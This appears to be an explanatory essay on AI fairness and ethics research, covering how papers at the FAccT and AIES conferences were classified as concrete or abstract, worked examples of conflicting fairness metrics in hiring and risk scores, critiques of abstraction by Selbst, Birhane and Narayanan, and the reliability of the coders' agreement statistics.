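# Concrete and Abstract Work in AI Ethics Research: Whether Papers Study Deployed Systems and the People They Affect

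## What counts as concrete research on AI ethics

AI ethics is the academic study of the moral and social problems that artificial intelligence raises, such as discrimination by software that ranks job applicants, or who is responsible for a harmful automated decision. Computer scientists do much of the work, together with philosophers, lawyers and social scientists, and their methods vary widely. Some prove theorems about what a fair decision rule can and cannot achieve. Others test software that a company or public agency already uses on people, or ask those people what happened to them. Critics inside the field complain that too much of the research doesn't deal with real systems, and several teams have tried to check this by reading papers and counting how many do.

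In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Birhane, Ruane and colleagues classified four years of conference papers as concrete or abstract, and labelled 52% of them concrete. They counted a paper as concrete if it approached an ethical concept through an existing application, a specific group of people or a particular social setting. An abstract paper lacked that context and worked from universal principles, thought experiments or a mathematical formulation. They concede that the line is not always clear and that a yes-or-no label is crude.

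The word "concrete" also covers several activities that have little to do with each other. It would apply to a paper that discusses hiring software at length but includes no hands-on work with a hiring product, and to one that tests such a product thoroughly but includes no conversations with applicants.

### FAccT and AIES

Much of the counting draws on two conferences. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) traces one of them, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), to workshops on fairness in machine learning that began in 2014. The first conference, then called FAT*, was held in New York in February 2018 with 17 peer-reviewed papers. According to its founding press release, the organisers wanted to bring the technical researchers from the workshops together with social scientists, lawyers and policy specialists. The Association for Computing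 Machinery (ACM), a professional society, took on the conference in 2019.

One of the first two best-paper awards went to a mathematical analysis of how much accuracy a classifier must lose to become fairer. The other went to a case study of a risk-prediction tool that child protection services used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) started in the same month in New Orleans. ACM and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) founded it together because they believed no single discipline could deal with the effects of AI on society. Its first call for papers listed fairness, value alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want), moral decision-making by machines, human-level AI and the control of AI. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists DeepMind Ethics & Society, IBM Research AI and the Future of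 Life Institute among the sponsors. AIES thus began with a more speculative agenda than FAccT, which grew out of work on the behaviour of particular classifiers.

*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classed 61% of the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 as science and engineering, 30% as humanities, social sciences and arts, and about 10% as law, with some papers in more than one class. FAccT's list of accepted papers for 2024 includes authors from Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as well as from universities and research institutes. The titles range from the theory of group fairness to a decision-support algorithm for child protection and New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools.

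Researchers treat the FAccT and AIES proceedings as a sample of the field because AI ethics has no agreed boundary, and a conference provides one. Laufer and colleagues make this point about FAccT and add that it has played a leading role in setting the research agenda. Birhane and colleagues call FAccT and AIES the top two venues where the community meets.

The sample still leaves out journals, law reviews and the conferences on human-computer interaction, where a good deal of work with affected people appears. It may also lack the full text of some accepted papers, because both conferences let authors publish only an abstract in the proceedings, an option meant for fields that prefer journals. Of the 224 FAccT items that Laufer and colleagues downloaded, 186 were full-length papers.

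### One question about hiring, asked in five ways

Hiring is a convenient example because the software is already widely used and governments have begun to regulate it. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) notes that New York City requires bias audits for certain hiring tools and that the European Union's AI Act classifies specified recruitment systems as high-risk. Suppose a program selects applicants for interviews, and a researcher wants to know whether it treats two groups fairly.

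A mathematician can answer part of this without leaving the desk. The counts below are invented, with 200 applicants in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, passed | 80 | 40 |
| Suitable, rejected | 20 | 10 |
| Unsuitable, passed | 20 | 30 |
| Unsuitable, rejected | 80 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 100 = 20% | 30 of 150 = 20% |
| False negative rate | 20 of 100 = 20% | 10 of 50 = 20% |
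| Precision | 80 of 100 = 80% | 40 of 70 = 57% |
| Pass rate | 100 of 200 = 50% | 70 of 200 = 35% |

The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the program passes. The false negative rate is the share of suitable applicants whom it rejects. Precision is the share of passed applicants who are suitable.

A group fairness metric compares one of these rates, or the pass rate, between groups. The program here looks fair on false positive and false negative rates, which are the same for both groups. But its precision differs by 23 percentage points, and its impact ratio, the lower pass rate divided by the higher, is 0.70. That ratio is below the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines.

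The disagreement comes from arithmetic, not careless programming. If *p* is the share of a group that is suitable, *t* is the share of suitable applicants who pass, and *f* is the false positive rate, then precision equals *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *t* and *f* are the same in both groups and neither is zero, precision rises with *p*, so groups with different shares of suitable applicants must have different precision. The programmer cannot fix this by adjusting the program for group B alone, because the false positive rates would then differ. To reach 80% precision while still passing 40 suitable people in group B, the program could pass only 10 unsuitable ones, which would lower that group's false positive rate to about 7%, compared with 20% for group A.

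This result holds for every imperfect screening program, and it would hold equally for loans or parole. Researchers can derive it without studying any real employer or applicant, but they need the table. In real hiring nobody can fill the table in, because an employer rarely learns how the people it turned away would have done the job.

Researchers can study fairness in hiring without hiring data by experimenting on benchmark datasets, which are ready-made public datasets on which many papers test their methods. The Adult Income dataset holds US census records, and the usual task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. A researcher can use high income as a stand-in for suitability for a job, train a model, compare its false negative rates for women and men, apply a correction and report how far the gap shrinks. Laufer and colleagues found that the ready-made datasets FAccT authors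 used most were Adult Income, COMPAS (records of criminal defendants) and German Credit (loan applicants). None of the three contains hiring decisions, and although the records describe real people, no organisation has ever used the researcher's model to make a decision about them.

A paper can also be about hiring, even in its title, without testing a hiring product. In a 2024 study of race and gender bias, for example, Wilson and Caliskan had language models rank the résumés of hypothetical candidates for various jobs. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) uses that study as its worked example because such data are typical of AI fairness evaluations.

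*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) came closer to practice by testing eight widely used AI platforms that people use to screen applicants, giving them matched fictitious résumés. Several platforms that looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience. A small gap between groups can therefore mean that a program is not judging anyone properly. Neither study could observe the rest of the sociotechnical system, meaning the people, rules and institutions through which the software acts. These include the instructions an employer writes, the cut-off it sets, and the recruiter who overrules the ranking or never looks at it.

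An audit tests an existing system's behaviour, from outside or with the operator's cooperation. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, FAccT 2021) reports an audit of pymetrics, a company whose software has job applicants play games and recommends those who play like an employer's best staff. With access to source code and data, the auditors concluded that the company ran its fairness check as advertised, holding back any model that failed the four-fifths rule on a test group. They examined only this check before deployment, not what happened to real applicants afterwards. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) object that pymetrics funded the research team and employed four of the audit paper's eight authors. They also criticise the conference for neglecting the people algorithms harm most.

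*AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the people affected, using interviews of about an hour each with 17 blind and low-vision job seekers. Participants said that AI hiring systems often misrepresented who they were professionally, and they found dealing with these systems dehumanising. Some used their own tools to get past the filters, and some refused to deal with certain systems at all. An error rate would capture almost none of this. However, the interviews cannot establish that an AI system caused any given rejection, because applicants see the employer's decision but not how it was made.

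### Three tests

The five studies differ in more than one respect, so three separate tests describe them better than a single scale from abstract to concrete. A paper passes the naming test if it names an existing application or a specific group of people. It passes the deployment test if it examines a deployed system, meaning one that an organisation uses on real people, rather than a prototype, a simulation or a model that the researchers trained for the paper. It passes the stakeholder test if the researchers learned anything from affected stakeholders, meaning people subject to a system's decisions or effects, whether or not they use it themselves.

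The theorem passes none of the three tests. The benchmark experiment fails the deployment and stakeholder tests, and it passes the naming test only if the paper ties the census records to hiring or to the position of women, which many such papers do in a sentence or two. Wilson and Caliskan's study passes only the naming test. The pymetrics audit passes the naming and deployment tests, though it did not examine outcomes. The interviews with blind and low-vision job seekers pass the naming and stakeholder tests but fail the deployment test, because the interviewers did not examine a system.

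A paper can pass only the deployment test or only the stakeholder test. A study that puts trolley problems to a commercial chatbot and scores the consistency of its replies examines a deployed system but names no application or group. Another study might gather people hurt by automated decisions in many different settings and report only the general principles of fairness they endorse.

Some papers are hard to classify. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* presents an experiment in which 1,919 US job seekers each made eight choices between hiring systems that differed in error rate, who made the final decision, the right to appeal and other features. The respondents may well encounter such software, but the systems were hypothetical, and the answers record people's preferences rather than how a system affected them. The experiment fails the stakeholder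 test on a strict reading but passes on a more lenient one, and such differences can greatly change the percentage of papers counted as concrete.

Classifying papers as concrete or abstract does not rank them by quality. An auditor can learn from the theorem that a product which satisfies one metric may have to violate another, and fieldwork would not reveal this.

The conferences' own categories cannot replace the tests, which require reading the papers. FAccT (2026) sorted its 325 accepted papers by main focus: 115 on evaluation, 78 on experiences and interactions, 40 on power and practice, 32 on system development and deployment, and 30 each on law and on normative questions. But the definitions it gave authors for that year allowed "experiences" to include people's responses to "real or envisioned" systems, and placed purely theoretical analysis under "system development and deployment".

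How common each kind of work appears depends on the test used to count it, and counting papers that name an application does little to show how many examine one in operation. Whether the mix is changing is harder to establish, partly because the pool keeps growing. FAccT (2025) received 812 submissions, up from 725 in 2024, and the 2026 conference received 985. The organisers also influence what researchers submit. AIES (2026) especially encouraged papers "grounded in real-world AI deployments and institutional settings", and FAccT's call for 2027 again rules out work on purely hypothetical concerns. A rising share of concrete papers could reflect such policies as much as any shift among researchers. Counting papers also cannot establish whether the mix matters, which depends on whether fairness results from theorems and borrowed data still hold once an organisation uses a system, and on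 whether research that involves affected people finds problems that the other methods miss.

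## Arguments for and against abstraction in fairness research

Computer science students learn to treat a system as a black box, described only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. Programmers call this abstraction, and it lets them use the same code to sort loan applications or X-rays. Much research on fair machine learning also uses abstraction. Researchers define fairness as a property of a model's inputs and outputs, such as equal error rates for two groups, and then build a model with that property. Critics think this approach leaves out the things that make a decision fair or unfair. Defenders of formal work answer that some facts about fairness hold for every system, and that nobody would find them by studying one system at a time.

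### Five traps

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) made the best-known case against abstraction. They had worked on fair machine learning themselves and considered most of the field's individual papers excellent on their own terms, but they objected to the method. They argued that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, so it is a mistake to look for it in the software alone. They described five "traps" that follow from this mistake.

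A researcher falls into the framing trap by modelling only part of the system that has to be fair. Some US courts, for instance, use software that scores how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing if released before trial. The vendor may guarantee that the scores treat racial groups alike to within some margin. But judges make the decisions, and they don't follow the scores consistently. Suppose the software recommends detention for 30% of the defendants in each of two groups, and judges follow every recommendation for one group but only half of those for the other. If they detain nobody else, the detention rates are 30% and 15%, even though the software still meets the vendor's guarantee. Selbst and colleagues advise researchers to include at least one social element in the model, such as the judge, and to make clear which parts of the system a guarantee covers.

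The portability trap arises because programmers prize code that works anywhere. A method for sorting people into two classes can be used to predict reoffending, loan default or who will be a bad employee, but its assumptions may not hold in every case. One such assumption is that the recorded data are close enough to the facts that matter. Selbst and colleagues illustrate the problem with the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of light bulbs and generators that French engineers had designed for West Africa. The equipment failed there, partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or how people paid for electricity. Reusing code labeled "fair" can lead to the same kind of mistake. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) reports that practitioners have found ready-made fairness toolkits hard to adapt to their own systems.

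The formalism trap is defining fairness badly, which can happen even when a model covers the right system in the right place. Researchers cannot use mathematics to choose between conflicting definitions, because the choice depends on what each error does to people. A résumé filter that wrongly rejects someone ends that person's chances, while wrongly passing someone takes only a little of the employer's time. In criminal justice, the worse error may be the false positive, which keeps a person locked up. There may also be no formula that captures fairness, since fairness partly concerns procedure. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for a legitimate reason is not, even though the outcome is identical.

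A fairness check that only applies the four-fifths rule leaves out much of the legal analysis. In US employment law, showing that one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's is only the first step in a discrimination case. The employer can respond that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the plaintiff can then point to an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to use.

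Software also changes the people around it, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. Judges who see a calculated sentencing score may defer to it because it looks rigorous, or they may resent a private company's influence on their work. A court may also come to favour keeping dangerous people off the streets over rehabilitation or retribution, because the score measures how dangerous someone is, which matters much less for those other purposes. In an older example, two otherwise identical hospitals acquired CT scanners, and radiologists and technicians used the machines in their existing power struggle.

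Solutionism, the fifth trap, is the assumption that the answer must involve technology. Someone who starts from the software never considers whether to build it. Selbst and colleagues suggest that missing a court date may, in practice, be a sign of poverty. If so, a court might do more good by providing bus fares and text reminders than by predicting more fairly who will fail to appear.

Researchers can partly answer the framing and ripple effect objections with larger models that include the judge. Selbst and colleagues accept that a model that includes the habits of one court no longer fits another court, let alone an employer. Enlarging the model would not fully answer the formalism and solutionism objections. However, their paper relies on reasoning, law and earlier studies of technology, and does not estimate how often supposedly fair software fails for any of these reasons.

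Gansky and McDonald (2022), in *CounterFAccTual*, apply the framing objection to FAccT itself. They argue that most of what decides whether an algorithm is fair happens after it leaves the lab, and that FAccT researchers concentrate on the lab. They compare the algorithm to an N95 mask, which a manufacturer can test without knowing whether the buyer will be a hobby carpenter in 2019 or a hospital administrator in 2022, who must check the supply far more carefully. They add that better documentation of datasets and models helps injured people only where working institutions can act on it, and they doubt that such institutions exist.

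### Whose experience the principles come from

Birhane and colleagues, who sorted the conference papers into concrete and abstract, also object to abstraction for philosophical reasons. Western moral philosophers, whether they judge acts by duties or by consequences, have looked for principles that hold at any time and in any place. This assumes that a principle can be separated from the circumstances in which someone thought of it, which Birhane and colleagues doubt. They argue that philosophers took the privileged white Western man as the standard human being, so supposedly universal principles reflect his experience. Researchers who base AI ethics on this philosophy also leave out other people's experience. Black feminism, care ethics and many African and Asian traditions more often begin with practical problems and with who holds power, but philosophy departments have few people who can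 teach them.

The argument also applies to fairness statistics. Birhane and colleagues write that people whom no algorithm has harmed may find it convenient to treat fairness as a number in a table, while those who have been harmed live with it every day. Removing bias from a dataset may even do damage if it gives the impression that the problem is solved. One of their examples is a computer system that the Kansas City police started using in the 1960s, in part to plan where to send officers. It used the race of people arrested and the number of crimes in each area. Because the city was segregated, the system led to heavier surveillance of Black residents. An analyst who checked only whether the crime counts were accurate would have missed this effect.

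The origin of a principle is a reason to suspect it, but doesn't refute it. A rule against punishing the innocent is just as sound if a privileged man thought of it first. The argument does support asking people with other experiences what a principle leaves out, and therefore doing research with affected stakeholders. Birhane and colleagues don't reject abstraction altogether. They concede that the line between abstract and concrete is blurred, and they call abstraction vital in mathematics and art, where it brings out patterns. Their thesis that algorithmic failures mostly harm people who are already marginalised is itself a generalisation from many cases.

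### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

A category error applies a word to the wrong kind of thing, as when someone asks what colour Tuesday is. Selbst and colleagues used the term in passing. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, made it the centre of an essay. Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton and a co-author of a textbook on fair machine learning. The argument has four premises:

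1. The question "is this algorithm fair?" concerns either the statistical properties of the software or the whole system that makes the decision.
2. The statistical properties of the software have only a loose connection with what happens to people.
3. Justice concerns what happens to people and what institutions owe them, so statistics about the software cannot answer a question about justice.
4. To judge the whole system, one needs a model of the organisation, the people it makes decisions about and the society around them, and the algorithm contains none of this.

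On either reading, an algorithm has no fairness of its own that would matter for justice. Narayanan proposes asking instead how to design "algorithmic bureaucracies", organisations in which officials and software make decisions together.

The second premise is empirical, and much of the argument depends on it. Narayanan's best evidence is Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of risk scores in Kentucky bail decisions. Statewide, the scores benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient while judges in racially mixed urban areas changed less, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Within a single county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. Nobody could have predicted the statewide gap from the software alone.

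But in Kentucky, the score affected defendants only through judges' decisions. If an employer lets a program reject applicants automatically, the program's error rates are almost the same as those applicants experience. The second premise could therefore be true of bail but not of automatic rejection. Narayanan does see some use in comparing error rates as a diagnostic that can alert people to discrimination in the wider system, but thinks nobody should treat them as a constraint to satisfy.

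Another part of the essay does not depend on the second premise. Journalists found that COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, had nearly twice the false positive rate for Black defendants as for white ones. Narayanan argues that even if they had found no gap, courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed, based on a score that defendants may be unable to understand or challenge.

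Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent auditors check whether the products predict job performance. When journalists tested one product that scores video interviews, adding a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to the same video raised the score considerably. Employers use such tools mostly for low-paid work in shops and call centres, so the indignity of being judged this way falls on poorer people, and a metric computed for one product doesn't measure that. Narayanan calls the push to make this software fair "a bandage for a bandage", because the software already covers up a hiring process that doesn't work.

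Some disputes are also political. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery, and Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. One can write a fairness definition to support almost any view of what Amazon should have done. Narayanan thinks the public should decide how much a company must do to make up for past injustice, because people will resist a standard they find unacceptable even if philosophers defend it well.

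The essay is a chapter in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 volume edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, from a series that pairs opposing views. The opposing chapter is "Can We Make Algorithms Fair?" by Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. As the editors summarise it, Mitchell considers fair algorithms a morally important aim but argues that no AI system can be "absolutely and wholly fair". Mitchell and Narayanan are thus both sceptics, and they disagree less than the pairing suggests. But if developers ought to pursue fairness in an algorithm even though they can never fully reach it, then the word "fair" does apply to algorithms and there is no category error. On Mitchell's view, developers still have work to do on the algorithm itself, whereas Narayanan would put most of the effort into the institution around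 it.

### What a theorem can settle

The formal approach is strongest when it proves results that hold for every system, but neither chapter defends it on that ground. The hiring example showed that equal error rates across groups can make precision unequal. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examines the reverse case, what happens to error rates when precision is equal.

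In a group of *N* people, a share *p*, the base rate, will reoffend. A score flags some of the group as high risk. The false negative rate (FNR), the false positive rate (FPR) and precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), have the same definitions as in the hiring example, with reoffenders replacing suitable applicants and a flag replacing a pass.

- The score correctly flags TP = *Np*(1 − FNR) people.
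- If it wrongly flags FP people, then PPV = TP / (TP + FP), which rearranges to FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
- There are *N*(1 − *p*) people who will not reoffend, so FPR = FP / (*N*(1 − *p*)).

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives Chouldechova's formula:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose precision is 0.7 and the false negative rate is 0.3 in both groups. The last two factors multiply to 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.3. In a group with a base rate of 50%, the first factor is 1 and the false positive rate is 30%. In a group with a base rate of 25%, the first factor is one third and the false positive rate is 10%. If each group has 1,000 people, the score wrongly flags 150 of the 500 non-reoffenders in the first group and 75 of the 750 in the second. A person who will not reoffend is three times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

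A programmer can change where this inequality appears but cannot remove it. Chouldechova lists three options, and the table shows the results of each for the same two groups.

| What differs between the groups | Precision (50% group, 25% group) | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 10% |
| False negative rate | 70%, 70% | 77%, 30% | 10%, 10% |
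| Precision | 70%, 44% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |

In the second row, the score misses about three quarters of the reoffenders in the first group. In the third row, most of the people it flags in the second group would not have reoffended. Chouldechova leans towards letting precision differ between the groups, at least in some cases, and found with real court records that tolerating even a small difference gave a designer much more freedom in how to build the score.

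Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores not divided into high and low. A score is calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to. When the groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect, the average calibrated score of reoffenders and that of non-reoffenders cannot both be equal across groups.

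These results apply to human decisions as much as to software. Chouldechova's conflict between equal precision and equal error rates disappears only if the groups have equal base rates, the system never flags anyone wrongly, or the system is useless because it never flags anyone correctly. If base rates differ and there are some false positives, a regulator can therefore reject a vendor's promise to provide both kinds of equality without examining the product.

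The formula does not determine which kind of equality to give up. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes some researchers who loosen the definitions until a solution exists and others who rank the metrics and give up the less important ones. Chouldechova agrees with the critics that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

The formula also takes the label as given. Court records show only who was caught reoffending, and Chouldechova points out that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the statistics then available. Suppose half of each group reoffends, and police catch all the reoffenders in the first group but only half in the second. The recorded base rates would be 50% and 25%, as in the worked example, although the groups reoffend at the same rate. The arithmetic would still be correct for the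 records, but an analyst could not tell from them whether the groups differed in offending or in policing.

How a risk score affects defendants depends on what officials do with it. Chouldechova considers a hypothetical rule that gives every high-risk defendant a long sentence and every low-risk defendant a short one. Among people who do not reoffend, the two groups' average sentences then differ by the difference between the long and short sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the long sentence is twelve months, the short one is zero, and the false positive rates are 30% and 10%, the average difference is 2.4 months. The rule directly links a statistical property to what happens to people, a kind of link that Narayanan considers weak. The link holds as long as judges follow the rule, but the Kentucky judges had no such rule.

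### General results and single cases

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) accept much of the criticism of technical work but still find four uses for it, none of which requires believing that a formula can make an institution just. It can measure a social problem precisely. It can force people to state their goals explicitly, which changes how they understand the problem. It can show the limits of technology, as the incompatibility results do. Finally, it can draw public attention to an old problem. Narayanan agrees about this last use, observing that bias is easier to quantify in one central program than in thousands of scattered human decisions, and that civil rights groups have benefited from this.

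There is also a case for conceptual work in its own right. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* argues that without a formal theory of bias, optimists can always find a contrived reason why an algorithm isn't biased, and pessimists can demand measures that contradict each other.

De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that organisations could not function without abstraction. In a public employment service, a data scientist and a caseworker understand different parts of the system, and each needs only a simplified account of the other's part. They call it misabstraction when someone leaves out a fact that matters, and they trace this error through the tender for a system that recommends jobs. Whether an abstraction omits a fact that matters is a more useful standard than a general preference for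 the concrete, because it depends on the abstraction's purpose. For example, Chouldechova's formula omits why base rates differ. The omission does no harm in a proof that two metrics conflict, but it would be a serious mistake in a decision about what a court should do.

Case studies have the opposite weakness, which is that their findings may not generalise. Selbst and colleagues nearly concede this when they warn that fairness concerns can differ so much between court jurisdictions that a system designed for one may not suit the next. If so, a researcher who has studied one court also knows little about the next. In Kentucky, for example, a researcher studying one rural county would have seen judges grow more lenient, and a researcher studying one city would have seen less change. Neither would have found the racial gap, which appears only in a comparison between counties, and making that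 comparison requires ignoring most of what is particular to each county.

One case can still disprove a general claim. If a bookshelf raises a candidate's score, the product is not measuring ability alone, and researchers don't need a larger sample to show that. A case can also reveal a mechanism that other researchers can look for elsewhere, such as judges responding differently to the same score.

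### Which claims evidence could test

Several claims in this dispute are empirical, although their authors often support them with examples or reasoning.

| Claim | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Officials can undo a score's fairness guarantee (Selbst and colleagues) | Record each recommendation beside the final decision and compare the gaps between groups |
| A method that works in one setting may fail in another (Selbst and colleagues) | Use one method in several courts or firms and measure the same outcomes |
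| A model's statistics have little to do with what happens to people (Narayanan) | Check, across many deployed systems, whether smaller gaps in error rates go with smaller gaps in outcomes |
| Most of what decides fairness happens after design (Gansky and McDonald) | Trace known harms back to choices made in design or in use |
| Fairness statistics miss what matters to the people harmed (Birhane and colleagues) | Compare the problems those people report with the problems a metric detects |

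Other claims cannot be tested this way. Field data can show whether base rates differ in a particular place, but they cannot overturn the incompatibility theorem. Nor can they settle whether only institutions can be fair, which is a conceptual question, or whether a state may detain people based on a prediction, which is a moral one. The claim that small improvements to an algorithm delay deeper reform, which Narayanan also mentions, is empirical but hard to test. Researchers would have to follow comparable institutions for years, some that had repaired their algorithms and some that had not.

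## The 2022 reading of four years of conference papers

Besides objecting to abstraction on philosophical grounds, Birhane and colleagues tried to find out how common it was in the papers that FAccT and AIES published from their first meetings in 2018 to 2021. They analysed 526 of the 535 papers. For each one, they read only the abstract, the introduction and the conclusion or discussion, then labelled the paper on up to three measures. Two people did this independently for 91% of the papers.

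A few papers did not fit the scheme. One examined what counts as good and bad behaviour under China's Social Credit System. The team found it compelling but could not place it in categories designed around fairness, which they saw as a fault in the categories.

### The three measures

The first measure is concreteness. A paper is concrete if it starts from an existing application, a group or a social setting, and abstract if it does not. The guidelines for readers also list if-then suppositions as one sign of an abstract paper.

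The second measure, disparity, uses five values to record how a paper deals with the possibility that an algorithmic system harms some people more than others.

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Strong | Exposing or tackling disparate impacts is the paper's main purpose |
| Medium | The paper engages with disparate impacts substantially, for example through legally protected attributes, but has another main purpose |
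| Weak | The paper mentions disparate impacts, perhaps in passing, without significant engagement |
| Agnostic | The paper mentions no impact of algorithmic systems on individuals, groups or communities |
| Inadequate | The paper may discuss disparate impacts, but naively or in a way that could itself add to them |

The team added "inadequate" partway through, after noticing the same problems in a handful of papers. Their example is a proposal for an algorithm to identify gang-related crimes, which does not discuss social conditions or harm to the people the algorithm would classify as gang members.

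The third measure, explicitness, applies only to strong, medium and weak papers. A paper is explicit if it unambiguously names the groups that suffer disproportionately, and implicit if it discusses harm without naming them.

### What the counts show

The team classed 272 papers, or 52%, as concrete. The table gives the share for each conference and year, with the number of concrete papers in brackets.

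| Year | AIES | FAccT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 38% (31) | 56% (9) | 41% (40) |
| 2019 | 51% (35) | 49% (20) | 50% (55) |
| 2020 | 32% (23) | 68% (47) | 50% (70) |
| 2021 | 64% (63) | 54% (44) | 59% (107) |
| All years | 47.6% (152) | 58% (120) | 52% (272) |

The separate columns for the two conferences do not show the gradual move toward concrete work that appears in the last column. FAccT's figure went up and down and finished two points below where it began. Its first figure is also based on only about 16 papers, so reclassifying one would move it by six points.

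Most of the overall 18-point rise comes from AIES. The percentages imply that AIES had about 81 papers in 2018 and 99 in 2021, while FAccT grew from about 16 to 81. If each conference had kept its 2018 share of concrete papers, the combined share would still have risen from 41% to about 46%, because FAccT, which had the higher share in 2018, made up more of the total by 2021. The rise in the concrete share within AIES adds about 14 points, and the slight fall within FAccT subtracts one.

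Even the AIES increase depends on the last year. If the team had stopped in 2020, they would have reported that AIES was becoming more abstract, because the share of concrete papers had fallen from 38% to 32%. The share then doubled the next year. That could be the start of a trend, or it could reflect that year's call for papers and reviewers.

The disparity labels changed more steadily. Over the four years, 40% of papers were agnostic, 31% weak, 17% medium, and about 12% either strong or inadequate. The agnostic share fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021, while medium and strong papers rose from 12% to 37%. At AIES the agnostic share fell every year, from 70% to 61%, 39% and 34%. At FAccT it rose from 12% at the tiny first conference to 32%, then fell to 28% and 22%. FAccT's growth accounts for about half of the combined fall, but AIES papers clearly became more likely to mention that algorithms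 affect people.

Mentioning an effect is a low standard, and Birhane and colleagues stress that agnostic and weak papers together were still the majority. Papers that dealt more fully with disparate impact also named the affected groups more often. About 38% of weak papers did so, compared with 76% of medium ones and 89% of strong ones. The team found this unsurprising, since it is hard to write mainly about unequal harm without saying who suffers it. Race and gender were by far the most common ways of defining these groups.

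At most about 35% of all papers both discuss disparate impact and name a group that suffers it, and that assumes every paper in the remaining 12% is strong. Since 52% of all papers count as concrete, roughly a third of the concrete papers must qualify in some other way, for instance by discussing an application.

### What agreement between the readers proves

Whether a paper engages with something "substantially" is a matter of judgement, so the team checked how often two readers gave the same label. Simple percentages can mislead here, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

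kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each call 50 of 100 papers concrete and 50 abstract, and give the same label to 96. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, both would have said "concrete" for a quarter of the papers and "abstract" for another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.92.

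The same 96 agreements would be less impressive if nearly all papers were in the same category. If each reader called 90 papers abstract and 10 concrete, chance agreement would rise to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa would drop to 0.78.

Birhane and colleagues report a kappa of 0.93 for concreteness, 0.91 for disparity and 0.92 for explicitness. Since their concrete and abstract papers were almost equal in number, a kappa of 0.93 implies that the two readers differed on only three or four papers in every hundred, or about 17 of the roughly 480 papers that had two readers. Settling all of these disagreements in the same direction would move the 52% by about three points, so careless or inconsistent reading is not a serious worry.

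The readers could have agreed with each other and still measured the wrong thing. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in education research. If observers record a pupil as engaged whenever the pupil raises a hand, they will agree almost perfectly but all miss the quiet pupils who are following closely. Similarly, two readers who call a paper concrete whenever it names an application will agree about nearly every paper, but their agreement doesn't show whether naming an application is a good sign of contact with the real world.

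High agreement on a difficult judgement also needs explaining. Thomas and colleagues point out that people usually agree less when a label requires interpretation, and that one well-established programme certifies classroom observers at a kappa of 0.6. The line between weak and medium engagement with disparate impact seems at least as open to interpretation as whether a pupil is bored. The team may have reached a kappa of 0.91 because its guidelines were unusually clear, because the readers shared an outlook, or because they had discussed so many papers together that they could predict one another's judgements.

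To help outsiders tell these apart, Thomas and colleagues want researchers to report who the raters were, how they developed their definitions and how they resolved disagreements. Birhane and colleagues describe developing their guidelines together over several rounds, but don't say how they settled cases where two readers differed. They also argue in the same paper that critical approaches are the most promising for AI ethics, so the people who designed and applied the categories had a stake in the result.

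That is common in this kind of work. Laufer and colleagues, who coded FAccT papers from the same four years, state that all five of them hold liberal, progressive or left-wing views, and that they began convinced that the conference needed more diverse topics and politics. Such a statement helps readers see where to look for bias, but does not remove it. A better check would be to give the written definitions to people who doubt the thesis and see whether they sort the papers the same way.

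### How little a paper needs to be concrete

The "concrete" label is closest to the naming test among the three set out at the start, because an application or a group is enough for a paper to receive it.

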